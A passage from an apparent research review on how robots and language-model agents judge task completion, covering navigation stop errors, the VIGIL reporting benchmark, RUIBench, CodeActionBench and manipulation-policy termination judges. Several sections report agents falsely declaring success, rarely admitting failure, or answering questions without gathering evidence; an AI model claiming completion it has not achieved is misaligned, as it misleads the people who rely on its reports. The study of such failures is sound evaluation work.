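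Song and colleagues reported a 9.3% gain in success rate over their starting agent, and a 51.2% improvement on episodes with longer paths. We would expect a larger gain on longer paths if the judge mainly prevents premature stops, since a longer path gives the agent more chances to stop too early. However, the agent received the simulator's list of visible objects. A robot with a real object detector would sometimes detect a target that isn't there, and the judge would then have to rely on incorrect information.

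These studies give reasonable support for treating the stop decision differently from movement, but they don't favor a particular design, because each changed several things at once. AlphaNav already has a dedicated stop output and a weighted loss, yet a third of its episodes still end before the agent gets near the goal. It has no separate check on the stop decision that uses other evidence. Its stop output and its steering use the same features, so a single misreading of the scene can cause errors in both.

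### Agents without navigation training

General-purpose models now navigate without a trained stop output. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) connected fourteen of them, including several Claude and GPT models, to a simulated robot. The models had one tool for taking a picture and another for moving or stopping. They reasoned in text about what they saw and stopped when they judged that they had arrived. On 100 episodes of R2R-CE, their success rates ranged from 38% to 83%, while a human tester with the same tools reached 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82.3%, only 2.4 points below its oracle success rate.

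Zhou and colleagues examined the 18 failures in one run of this model. The agent ended all of these episodes itself, seven of them within the first 100 of the 500 permitted actions. In seven failures it had followed the wrong branch or chosen the wrong object, such as the first glass display case it saw. In four it kept widening its search instead of returning to an earlier decision, and in two the building's geometry blocked it without any signal that it was stuck. The other five were true stop errors, in which the route was essentially right and at least 380 actions remained, but the agent stopped in the wrong place. In one, it stopped at a box on the wall at the mouth of a hallway instead of walking down to the door. In another, it stopped about 1.5 metres short of a bar counter. Another session of the same model assigned these categories after reading the logs and images, and no person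 checked them.

The five stop errors ended between 3.03 and 3.99 metres from the goal, whereas AlphaNav typically fails more than 5 metres away. A general-purpose model seems much less likely to stop in a place that looks nothing like the description, but it can still misjudge how close it must be to count as "at the counter" in the benchmark.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues reported even higher scores in *Ask to Evolve* (October 2026), with an agent built on GPT-6 Astra. The agent had access to depth images and its own position, and it could question a guide, a second copy of the model that had access to the target's location. It succeeded in all 100 episodes of each of four benchmarks, two for routes and two for objects. Across the study, only five of 700 episodes and task sequences failed. According to Sheng and colleagues, the agent had identified the right target in every recorded failure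 but stopped outside the allowed distance. In one case it stopped 0.73 metres from a bookcase when the limit was 0.25 metres.

The agent relied heavily on the guide to recognise when it had arrived. When Sheng and colleagues ended each episode at the agent's first question about whether it had arrived, success fell from 100% to 90% on R2R-CE and to 69% on HM3D-OVON, an object search with a wide range of targets. These figures understate what the agent could do alone, because it would not necessarily have stopped where it asked. Without any questions, it succeeded in 86% of the R2R-CE episodes.

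Stricter distance limits can't be the main reason for the larger drop in object searches, although Sheng and colleagues relate the two. Their other object search, HM3D v2, has a stricter limit than HM3D-OVON (0.1 metres compared with 0.25), yet success there fell only to 89%. On HM3D-OVON the agent's average final distance from the goal was 1.57 metres, so it asked at least some of its questions from metres away and may have been looking at the wrong object.

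### How much depends on the distance limit

An agent that finds the right bookcase but stops half a metre too far away may not have failed at anything that matters. Zhou and colleagues asked a volunteer without a research background to search for objects using the same camera view and controls as the models. They then scored the same 100 episodes per benchmark under different limits.

| Allowed distance | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
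|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 43% | 55% | 29% |
| 0.25 m | 79% | 77% | 64% |
| 1 m | 85% | 89% | 71% |
| 1 m, or target in view | 97% | 93% | 85% |

The volunteers, one per benchmark, rated their own success above 95%. Under the original evaluation's 0.1-metre limit, a person who almost always finds the object would appear to fail about half the time or more.

The limit also causes problems because it applies to the agent's distance from viewpoints that the benchmark's creators marked around each object. In one episode, the agent stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, but all the marked viewpoints were on other sides, the nearest 1.61 metres away. In another, it stopped in front of a television that nobody had marked, and the simulator measured nearly 18 metres to the closest marked viewpoint. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 63 failed object searches by Claude Opus 5.5, all scored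 with the 1-metre limit, and found that the target was visible in 39.

Counting every visible target as a success would be too generous, though. A robot can see a television from across a living room, but it must come closer to switch it on. With the visibility rule, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on MP3D rises from 69% to 88%. The share of searches that a person would accept probably lies between these two figures.

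For route following, the 3-metre limit affects strong agents more than weak ones. In the run with 18 failures, seven ended less than 4 metres from the goal, so a 4-metre limit would have raised success from 82% to 89%. AlphaNav's failures mostly aren't caused by the strict limit, since extending it to 5 metres would add only about 10 points to its 53.3% success rate and leave nearly a third of its episodes ending too far away. A fixed distance can also be too lenient, since an agent passes if it stops in the hallway 2 metres outside the right bedroom.

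### When the goal cannot be found

In all these benchmarks, the stop action means only that the agent has arrived. An agent that has searched everywhere and concluded that the goal is missing or out of reach has no correct way to end the episode. On a second benchmark with longer directions, Karim and colleagues found 99 of 3,669 episodes with no walkable path to the goal. Those episodes count as failures whatever the agent does.

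A wrong stop and a timeout both score zero, so the scoring also encourages guessing. If an agent has one action left and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is in the right place, stopping has an expected score of 0.05 and any other action scores zero. Two of the 18 failures that Zhou and colleagues examined fit this pattern, since the agent stopped after at least 490 of its 500 actions. Guessing near the limit can't explain the seven stops within the first 100 actions, when the agent still had ample time to look around.

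In 15 of the 18 failures, the agent reported in its closing message that it could not confirm its arrival, and in two more it reported that it had not reached the goal. The benchmark ignores these messages, but they would matter to someone waiting at home, who could send a robot back to look again if it reported that it was lost.

A blocked agent can also ask for help. Sheng and colleagues also tested their agent on a real robot, which they told to return to a room. The door had been open when the robot left, but was now closed. The robot asked a person nearby to open it, rather than stopping outside or searching for another entrance. It then took new pictures to check that the way was clear, and went in.

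## Language-model agents that must report when they are done

*Done, But Not Sure* introduced VIGIL in May 2026, a benchmark that scores what an agent writes when it stops, which navigation benchmarks usually ignore. Language models do small household jobs in a simulator, and an episode counts as a success only if the job is done and the agent's final report is correct. Checking both distinguishes an agent that never turned on the lamp from one that turned it on but then moved on without reporting it.

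### What VIGIL measures

VIGIL has 1,000 episodes, 125 in each of eight task families, set in simulated houses. At each step the model receives a single image from the robot's viewpoint. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by giving its position in the image, or submit a report. Its only memory is a text record of the last 20 turns, so it cannot look back at earlier images. It can tell whether an action worked only from the next image. If it tries to open a refrigerator from too far away, for example, the next image shows the refrigerator still closed.

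Submitting a report ends the episode. The report contains a short justification and a status, such as "success", "fail", "on", "off", "open" or "closed". An evaluator compares the status with the hidden state of the simulator and computes two scores:

- W is 1 if the world is in the goal state when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise
- B is 1 if W is 1 and the agent has also submitted a report that matches the hidden state

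The averages of W and B over all episodes are percentages. The gap, W − B, is the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task but did not correctly report it.

A report is false if its status contradicts the hidden state, and a false report of success is a false completion. If the agent reaches the step limit without reporting, the outcome is no-report exhaustion, which is a missed stop if the task was already complete. Episodes also end when the agent takes too many invalid actions.

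### Two agents that complete equally many tasks

The researchers tested 20 models and analysed ten of them in detail. The table shows W and B for two of the ten, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B.

| Family | What the agent must do | Step limit | Doubao, W / B | InternVL, W / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | Click on a named object | 5 | 76.8 / 75.2 | 79.2 / 16.0 |
| Distance approach | Move to within 1.5 m of a visible object | 12 | 44.8 / 41.6 | 57.6 / 18.4 |
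| View search | Bring a hidden object into view | 20 | 29.6 / 29.6 | 50.4 / 36.8 |
| State verification | Report whether an object is on or off, open or closed | 5 | 94.4 / 80.0 | 86.4 / 55.2 |
| Approach and interact | Go to a visible object and, for example, open it | 25 | 42.4 / 37.6 | 31.2 / 7.2 |
| Search and interact | Find the object first | 35 | 5.6 / 4.8 | 7.2 / 0.0 |
| Sequential manipulation | Move an object in several steps | 30 | 19.2 / 17.6 | 5.6 / 4.8 |
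| Constraint resolving | Deal with an obstacle first | 40 | 10.4 / 10.4 | 1.6 / 0.8 |
| All | | | 40.4 / 37.1 | 39.9 / 17.4 |

The two models left the world in the goal state almost equally often, but Doubao's B was more than twice InternVL's. InternVL reached the goal state in 399 episodes and earned credit for 174 of them. It never submitted a report in 201 of the other 225, and it submitted a wrong one in the remaining 24. Most of its actions after completing a task were movement commands.

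Pixel grounding accounts for 79 of those 225 episodes, more than any other family. A click on the right object changes nothing in the scene, so the next image doesn't show the agent that it has finished, and an agent that clicks again hasn't necessarily overlooked anything. But Doubao had the same images and reported correctly after nearly every successful click, so the agent has the information the task requires.

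When agents reported correctly, they did so quickly. Each of the ten models averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 steps from first reaching the goal state to submitting a correct report. The short step limits partly explain this, since the delay in a five-step episode cannot exceed four steps. InternVL averaged 1.4 steps, so it seems to have reported completion either promptly or, in half of the cases, not at all.

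### Reports without progress

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed in the opposite way. They almost always submitted a report, but it was false in 54.0% of GPT-5.4's episodes and 69.9% of Claude's.

The evaluator also tracked progress on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the distance to the target, the state of the object and similar conditions. Across the ten models, 65–88% of false reports of success came at exactly zero progress. Claude made 650 false reports, 88% of them at zero. The researchers could not tell from the agents' behaviour whether the models had misjudged what they saw or had used the report as a default way to end the episode.

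However, an agent with zero progress may still have acted. In a pixel-grounding task, an agent that clicks on the wrong pan has presumably made no progress by this measure, although it may only have confused two pans.

A report can be counted as false even when its answer is correct. In one state-verification episode, Claude had to report whether a microwave was open or closed. The microwave was closed and visible in the first image, but Claude turned away, walked up to a blue microwave on a counter and reported "closed". The evaluator counted this as a false report, evidently because the target microwave was no longer in view. This rule is strict, but it stops an agent from getting credit for a lucky guess.

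### Why a small gap can mislead

Claude's gap was 4.1 points, compared with 22.5 for InternVL, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean more reliable reporting. An agent that ended every episode by claiming success would never leave a completed task unreported, so its gap would be zero in every family except state verification. B does not penalize this behaviour, because an unfinished task scores zero whether the agent claims success, admits failure or submits nothing.

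The researchers therefore interpret the gap together with the rate of false reports. The table also gives the share of an agent's reports that earned credit, calculated from the researchers' counts. A report earned credit if the task was complete and the report was correct.

| Model | W | B | Gap | False reports, share of episodes | Reports that earned credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 24.6% | 69% |
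| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 8.9 | 18.4% | 66% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | about 10% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 37.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 54.0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 69.9% | 23% |

The last column is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to believe a robot's report. InternVL has by far the largest gap of the six, but the few reports it makes are much more trustworthy than Claude's.

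The counts also show that some models rarely reported failure. If we subtract the correct and false reports from all reports, at most 13 reports of failure remain for Claude's 748 unfinished tasks, and at most six for Gemini's 423. GPT-5.4 reported failure more often, at most 108 times in 708 unfinished tasks.

### Telling agents when they are blocked

Agents may fail to report because they waste their steps walking into furniture or reaching for things too far away. The researchers tested this by running the ten models again with two extra signals after each action. One indicated that the agent's path was blocked, and the other that the agent was too far from the object to act on it. Physical robots often get similar information from their joints and motor controllers. Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete.

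The table shows W before and after this change, along with B/W, the share of completed tasks that the agent reported correctly.

| Model | W, before → after | Completed tasks correctly reported, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% → 71.6% | 98% → 97% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% → 52.5% | 92% → 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% → 53.3% | 86% → 91% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% → 54.7% | 81% → 91% |
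| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% → 33.7% | 85% → 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7% → 34.7% | 86% → 80% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5% → 32.5% | 72% → 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% → 27.9% | 84% → 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% → 41.8% | 48% → 52% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% → 39.3% | 44% → 48% |

The first four models completed many more tasks and reported nearly all of the additional ones. Qwen3.6-27B improved most at reporting, and the share of its episodes that ran out of steps without a report fell by 17.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B, MiMo and Claude completed slightly more tasks but correctly reported a smaller share of them. InternVL ran into obstacles less often, 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but completed no more tasks and still didn't report most of the ones it completed.

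The researchers concluded that better acting doesn't automatically bring better reporting. But the six weaker models hardly improved at acting, with none gaining more than 4.5 points in W, so their results can't show how much acting better would have helped their reporting.

The signals also affect judgement directly. An agent that tries to open a refrigerator and learns that it was too far away knows that the refrigerator is still closed. This may be why Claude's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, the largest drop, while its average episode grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps. Its B rose by only 0.9 points, and episodes without a report rose by 8.5. The other 13 or 14 points must be honest admissions of failure or episodes with too many invalid actions. Honest admissions would be an improvement for the robot's owner, but they don't raise B.

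### Whether acting and judging are separate abilities

*Done, But Not Sure* presents acting and judging completion as separate dimensions. The comparison of Doubao with InternVL supports this, and so do the two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. The thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, completed fewer tasks than the standard version (30.7% vs. 39.2%) but had a higher B (26.4% vs. 18.9%). The two scores clearly measure different things, but it is less certain that B measures judgement, because the agent must also express its judgement in the required format.

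RoboBrain2.5-4B had a B of zero in state-verification episodes because of the format of its reports, although it had the object in view in 94.4% of them. It only reported "success" or "fail", never "open", "closed", "on" or "off", so it may have recognised many of the states correctly.

GPT-5.4 seems to have had the reverse problem. Only 302 of its 540 false reports claimed success, and state verification can account for at most 35 of the rest. The other 200 or so came from tasks that called for "success" or "fail". Most of these tasks were unfinished, so "fail" would have been correct, but the agent presumably reported something like "open". In the approach-and-interact family, GPT-5.4 completed 13 tasks and got credit for only one, although it almost always submitted a report after completing a task. An agent that reports "open" after opening a refrigerator has used the wrong label but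 may well have judged the result correctly.

The researchers acknowledge that requiring a report may cause failures that a plain stop action would not. To test how much the wording of the instructions matters, they removed two sentences that warn against claiming success too easily. Across 20 open-weight configurations, overall B changed by at most 4.8 points. But within state verification, B fell from 47.2% to 20.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B and rose from 51.2% to 71.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Overall B barely changed when the researchers repeated runs with the same instructions, so chance is unlikely to explain shifts this large. The main types of failure therefore don't depend on those two sentences, but the score within a single family, such as state verification, can.

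All the episodes also took place in one simulator, AI2-THOR, and agents could not see their earlier images. A robot that could compare the scene before and after an action might more easily recognise that its task is complete.

### What newer models report

Several of these models were already old when the researchers tested them. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. Not every newer robot study tests whether a model can judge when a task is complete. In *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (Wang, Huai and colleagues, 2026), the simulator ends the episode when its checks detect success or failure, and the agent's final report does not affect its score.

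Two other studies compared the agent's final claim with a hidden check. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated manipulation tasks, such as setting a table or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agent had to declare completion or give up before it ran out of turns or time, because reaching the goal did not end the episode. Claude succeeded in 70.1% of episodes and GPT-6 Astra in 72.2%, averaged over 13 ways of controlling the robot.

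InternVL's main failure had disappeared. The percentages that Bai and colleagues report imply that practically every successful episode ended with the agent declaring the task complete. But 82.1% of Claude's failed episodes and 70.9% of GPT-6 Astra's also ended that way. About a quarter of Claude's declarations were false, as were just over a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's.

The agents often had evidence that they had failed, because they automatically received new camera images after each movement. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed the final images to a fresh copy of a model that had not taken part in the episode. It recognised 70.2% of Claude's false declarations and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's as failures. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was the same model as the agent, so poor vision can't explain most of its false declarations. GPT-6 Astra made 92.1% of these false declarations without taking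 another look. The usefulness of such a judge also depends on how often it rejects real successes.

Bai and colleagues also gave Claude automatic checks of whether each grasp or placement had worked. Without the checks, Claude falsely declared completion in 14 of 16 failed episodes (87.5%). With them, it did so in 13 of 16 (81.2%), or in 15 of 20 (75.0%) when the robot also retried failed actions automatically. The last percentage is lower only because more episodes failed, and each version was tested on only 60 episodes. As in VIGIL, information about individual actions did little to help the agent judge the whole task. A robot can place every domino without dropping one and still leave gaps too wide for the row to fall.

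*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was much more likely to report its failures. The agents attempted each of 25 simulated manipulation tasks three times. They were told to end the episode when the task was complete or when they could not proceed, and to state whether they had succeeded. The table shows how the failed attempts ended.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | No claim |
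|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared test software | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Every attempt that ended without a claim had reached a limit on time or tool calls. False reports of failure were very rare, with one from GPT-6 Astra and one from Claude.

GPT-6 Astra therefore claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts here, compared with 70.9% in RUIBench. Even with only 20 failures, this difference is too large to be chance. The tasks differ, and failure may be easier to see in some than in others. The commands for ending an episode also differ. RUIBench has separate commands for declaring completion and giving up, while Lyu and colleagues gave their agents one command with a field for success or failure. An agent that has nothing left to try may be more likely to enter "failure" in that field than to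 choose a command called "give up". If so, the format of the report affects strong models as well, but nobody has tested this by changing only the command.

Misunderstanding the goal is a less likely explanation for these models' failures. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out tasks under unusual rules, such as a particular order for stacking objects. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of questions about the robot rules but completed only 20% of those tasks.

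### Right answers without the evidence

A final report can also be correct when the agent has not done the work. *Answering Without Arriving*, an audit from November 2026, examined agents that move through a simulated house towards a target, such as a sink, and then answer multiple-choice questions about what they passed. The questions are based on a reference route to the target, so an agent that goes elsewhere may never see the evidence.

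The main agent used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model. It reached the target in none of 200 episodes but answered 45.5% of 800 questions correctly. Random guessing would have scored 33.0%. The same model scored 45.4% when given only the question, the answer choices and the name of the target's room, without any images. When the researchers replayed the reference route and gave the model selected images from it, its score rose to 57.4%.

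The agent never arrived, partly because of the test itself. It chose each action from the current image alone, with no record of its earlier actions. It travelled 1.03 metres on average, and 172 episodes ended because it had not changed position for eight steps. Turning on the spot counted towards those eight steps, so an episode could end while the agent was still looking around.

The near-identical scores of 45.5% and 45.4% suggest that the agent gained nothing from its own images. But the results for different types of question show that the images did change its answers:

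| Type of question | No images | Agent's own images | Images from the reference route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object was there | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Which room an object was in | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Which object came into view first | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Whether an object went out of view | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |

The agent's images lowered its score on the first two types, probably because it had looked at the wrong part of the house. They raised its score on the other two, and the effects nearly cancelled out.

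The high score for objects that went out of view does not prove that the agent saw them disappear. For these questions, the reference images could show the object's first and last appearances but leave out the later image in which it was gone. A model answering from those images had reason to conclude that the object was still there.

Some questions also came with clues to their answers. When asked how many rooms the robot had entered, a model could count the reference images it had received and be right 59.5% of the time without using what they showed. It scored 68.1% with those images, so much of that score may come from counting. On questions about which object came first, the model scored 60.3% when given only the answer choices.

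A second agent, built on the specialised model MomaGraph-R1, also never reached a target. It answered questions only after ending the episode itself, but most of its episodes ended because it was stuck. It gave usable answers to 128 of the 800 questions, and 54 were correct. Its accuracy was 42.2% on the questions it answered, close to the first agent's score, but 6.8% on all 800.

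## Robot manipulation policies with no stop output

Many of the vision-language-action models (VLAs) that control robot arms can't end an episode themselves, so something else has to. They have no learned stop like QT-Opt's, no terminate mode like RT-1's, and no equivalent of the report that agents in *Done, But Not Sure* could submit to end an episode.

### Blocks of motor commands

A VLA usually receives the current camera images, the instruction and proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper). It outputs a short block of future actions, called an action chunk. In LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind most of the results below, each action is seven numbers, six for moving and turning the gripper and one for opening or closing it. Most of the policies in *PermVLA* (2026) predict 16 actions at a time. The robot carries out the first eight, then the policy predicts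 a new chunk from new images.

At best, such a policy can approximate stopping by outputting a chunk of near-zero movements, but training gives it little reason to do so. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some data pipelines also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. The training data therefore contain no examples in which holding still is the right response. After finishing a task, the policy still outputs a chunk, even though no demonstrator ever acted in the scene it now faces.

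Short chunks can also keep a robot from finishing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models*, studied policies that predict both actions and a short video of the future. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the robot often held an object above its container without letting go. Each prediction covered only 1.6 seconds, and continuing to hold the object was plausible each time the policy predicted again. When the same kind of model generated five seconds at once, the release appeared more often.

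Kim and colleagues' remedy strengthens the influence of the most relevant words in the instruction and needs no retraining. Average success on three tasks rose from 69% to 75%, and the share of failures caused by a missing final step fell from 79% to 40%. If those shares cover all failures, then with 50 attempts per task, failures of this kind fell from about 37 to 15. Other failures rose from about 10 to 23, offsetting more than half of that reduction.

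### The simulator stops the robot

LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on a stove. In the standard evaluation, the simulator checks the goal condition and ends the episode as soon as it is met. This is an oracle stop, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a policy can stop on its own.

*PermVLA* tests what happens without this help. Three versions of a policy had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, and each ran for the full 520 steps from the same starting state. The version with standard training first met the goal at step 240, then lost it four times. At the end the pot lay on its side, which still counted as success. The version trained with the paper's method met the goal at step 265 and kept it, but its pot was tilted 30 degrees and the gripper was still touching it. The third version never met the goal.

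The goal condition is partly to blame. It requires the stove to be on, the pot to touch the stove and the pot's reference point to lie in a region above the burner, but it doesn't require the pot to stand upright or the robot to let go. The demonstrations also give limited guidance on finishing. Of the 41 demonstrations for this task, 38 ended with a command to open the gripper, typically only nine recorded steps after the robot began to open it. The other three ended with a command to close it.

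The researchers chose this starting state because of how the three versions had performed on it before, so it can't show how often policies undo their own work. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *World-Env*. They trained five existing policies on only five demonstrations per task and evaluated them twice, once with the simulator's stop and once running every episode to the step limit. The table gives average success across the four suites.

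| Policy | Simulator stops at success | Runs to the limit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 74.9% | 63.1% | −11.8 |
| UniVLA | 74.8% | 65.4% | −9.4 |
| π0 | 61.1% | 54.9% | −6.2 |
| OpenVLA | 60.7% | 50.6% | −10.2 |
| π0-FAST | 55.0% | 38.8% | −16.3 |

The loss from continuing to act after success depended on the task. OpenVLA-OFT lost 13 points in the Spatial suite, where the robot puts a bowl on a plate, but only 0.4 points in the Object suite, where it drops things into a basket, presumably because an object in a basket is harder to disturb. π0 gained 2.6 points in the Object suite. Continuing to act cannot cause a gain, since any episode that ends in the goal state must have reached it, so separate evaluations evidently differ by a few points by chance. Policies trained on more demonstrations might also behave better after success.

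### Acting as if the task were done

A policy without a stop output cannot declare a task complete, but it can act as if the task were complete. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a lack of significant change in the robot's actions as an implicit declaration of completion, and calls it a false completion if the camera images show that the goal has not been met. By this definition, a robot that is stuck also counts as declaring completion. The paper also uses "false completion" for a robot that drops an object and carries on to the place where it should have put it.

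They blame the policy's reliance on proprioception. To test this, they told a real robot arm to put a cup in a box and made its gripper close too early, next to the cup. The joint readings then suggested a successful grasp, but the images showed an empty gripper. They ran 50 trials with the joint readings and 50 with them set to zero.

| Input to the policy | Carried on to the box | Went back to the cup | Success in normal use |
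|---|---|---|---|
| Images and joint readings | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Images only | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

This is good evidence that the joint readings caused many of the errors. An empty gripper could fool QT-Opt's scripted stop in a similar way. The joint readings can't explain all of the errors, though, because the robot still carried on in a third of the trials without them. The drop in normal success is harder to interpret. If the policy had always received real joint readings in training, a row of zeros was unfamiliar input, and a policy trained on images alone might do better than 40%.

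ReViP keeps the joint readings and adds a second model, a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Once per action chunk, this model processes the scene to identify the current stage of the task, for example that the cream cheese has fallen out of the gripper. A numerical summary of this assessment strengthens some of the policy's visual features and weakens others. The method helps the robot detect unfinished work, but the policy still has no stop output, so the robot has no new way to end an episode.

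Li and colleagues tested this on eight altered LIBERO tasks. In five, the object falls during the attempt. In two, it swaps places with a similar object, and in one, both the object and its destination move. π0, the policy on which ReViP builds, succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary LIBERO episodes but 36% of episodes in the altered tasks. ReViP reached 59% on the altered tasks, or 62% with a larger, 72-billion-parameter observer. In the tasks with falling objects, success rose from 37.6% to 62.4% with the small observer. The time per prediction increased from 45 to 62 milliseconds.

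These figures are success rates, not counts of false completions. A robot that notices a fallen bottle but fails to pick it up again scores the same as one that carries its empty gripper to the basket. The benchmark therefore shows that ReViP recovers better, but it is only indirect evidence that ReViP makes fewer false completions.

ReViP also did better than π0 on a real robot arm. When the object fell during the attempt, ReViP succeeded 15 times out of 20 and π0 succeeded 7 times. In a further 60 attempts under harder conditions, including distracting objects and a different camera, ReViP succeeded 44 times and π0 22 times.

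### A judge that compares pictures

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing Precisely*, leave the policy unchanged and add an outside judge that can stop the robot. Their system, VLA-SCT, stores camera images from past successes. At each step it calculates the correlation r between the pixels of the current image and those of each stored image, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

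S = (r + 1)/2

The robot stops if the highest score exceeds a set threshold. The judge needs no training, and a uniform change in brightness or contrast does not affect the score.

But every pixel counts equally toward the score. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, an object 20 pixels across covers less than 1% of the area. Images of a cup on a plate and a cup just beside the plate may therefore get nearly the same score, while a small shift of the camera could lower the score across the whole image. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their judge stopped the robot too early or failed to stop it.

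In LIBERO's Spatial suite, the judge alone raised OpenVLA's success rate from 83.2% to 85.6%. It raised the rate from 87.4% to 91.2% when added to a second module that corrects poor movements. If each figure comes from the usual 500 episodes, the first gain is 12 episodes, or about one standard error, and the second is 19 episodes, or about two standard errors.

It is also unclear how the judge could have produced either gain. Zhang and colleagues say it prevented timeouts after the task was complete. Under LIBERO's standard rule, the simulator ends the episode as soon as the task is complete, so these timeouts can't occur and an additional judge can only cause premature stops. They don't mention changing this rule. They tested the method only in simulation, so they don't show whether image matching would work with a real camera.

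### A termination head on a frozen policy

*SEES* puts the stopping decision inside the policy by adding a termination head, the small network described in the first section, to a frozen VLA. The system divides long kitchen tasks into sub-tasks and uses the head to detect when each one is over.

The labels come from demonstrations. The label rises gradually from 0 to 1 over 32 frames centred on the moment of completion, because switching from "not done" to "done" at a single frame would give the head few positive examples. A second output learns to predict progress towards that moment. At run time, once the termination probability has stayed at 0.95 or above for three consecutive steps, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and starts the next sub-task.

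The researchers compared the head with Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model used as an outside monitor. After every chunk, the monitor received the instruction and current images from three cameras, then classified the sub-task as complete or incomplete. The comparison covered 243 sub-task attempts from 100 runs of two kitchen tasks.

| Measure | Termination head | Vision-language monitor |
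|---|---|---|
| False success, share of failed attempts | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Average timing error | 10.8 steps | 112.6 steps |
| Accuracy in identifying the first failed sub-task | 92.0% | 45.0% |
| Average F1 score for successes and failures | 94.0% | 59.9% |

If a method never signalled success, the researchers counted its signal as arriving at the time limit, so each missed completion could count as an error of hundreds of steps. The monitor's timing error of 113 steps therefore doesn't mean that it typically noticed success that late. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, suggests that it missed roughly half of the real completions, so missed stops were probably a bigger problem for it than false successes.

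The head's 3.3% may also understate how often it would stop the robot too early. The robot kept moving after each signal so that both methods could judge the same recordings. If the head signalled success too early but the robot went on to complete the sub-task, the outcome apparently counted as correct and only the timing as wrong. In real use, the early signal would have stopped the robot before it finished.

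The comparison was an audit of recorded attempts in which the simulator decided when the robot moved on. The researchers say it does not show that task success improved or that vision-language monitors are weak in general. They also ran the system with the head, rather than the simulator, in control, before any further training of the policy. The table compares these results with those from giving the same policy the whole instruction at once.

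| Policy and tasks | Whole instruction | Sub-tasks with termination head |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, familiar tasks | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| GR00T N1.5, new tasks | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| RLDX-1, familiar tasks | 20.4% | 17.6% |
| RLDX-1, new tasks | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Success fell in three of the four cases. The head may not have caused the drop, because the researchers suspect that the unfamiliar short instructions given to the policy were one cause. To isolate the head's effect, they would have to keep the same sub-tasks and change only the method for ending them. The study used only simulators, and the researchers leave tests on physical robots to future work.

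### Inside the policy or outside it

A head inside the policy needs little compute and responds quickly. SEES adds one hidden layer of 512 units and outputs a probability for every action. The vision-language monitor has 32 billion parameters, ran on its own 80-gigabyte processor and could respond only at the end of a chunk.

But like AlphaNav's stop output, such a head may make the same mistakes as the policy. If joint readings lead the policy to act as if an empty gripper were holding an object, a head that uses the same features could well signal that the grasp is complete. The termination head in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) also shares its underlying network with the part that generates the movements. Testing SEES's head on Li and colleagues' falling objects would directly show whether it has this weakness.

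An outside judge can use different evidence, such as another camera or a video of the whole attempt. It can still be wrong, especially when the final state looks almost the same as the state before it. For instance, a single picture of a closed drawer doesn't show whether the robot put anything inside. SEES's monitor received only current images, while World-Env's judge received 32 frames from the attempt so far.

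SEES also compares a trained head with an untrained monitor, so part of the difference may come from training rather than from where the judge is placed. World-Env's judge is a general vision-language model with a small trained output layer. Xiao and colleagues used it to supply rewards and end episodes while they trained a policy in a learned simulation. Policies trained with this judge averaged 79.6% success on LIBERO, compared with 71.2% when the same kind of model lacked the trained output layer. Training can evidently improve an outside judge a lot.

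Its threshold still involves a trade-off. Xiao and colleagues' percentages correspond to a test of 40 cases, 14 of them successes:

| Threshold | Successes recognised | False alarms in 26 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 of 14 | 7 |
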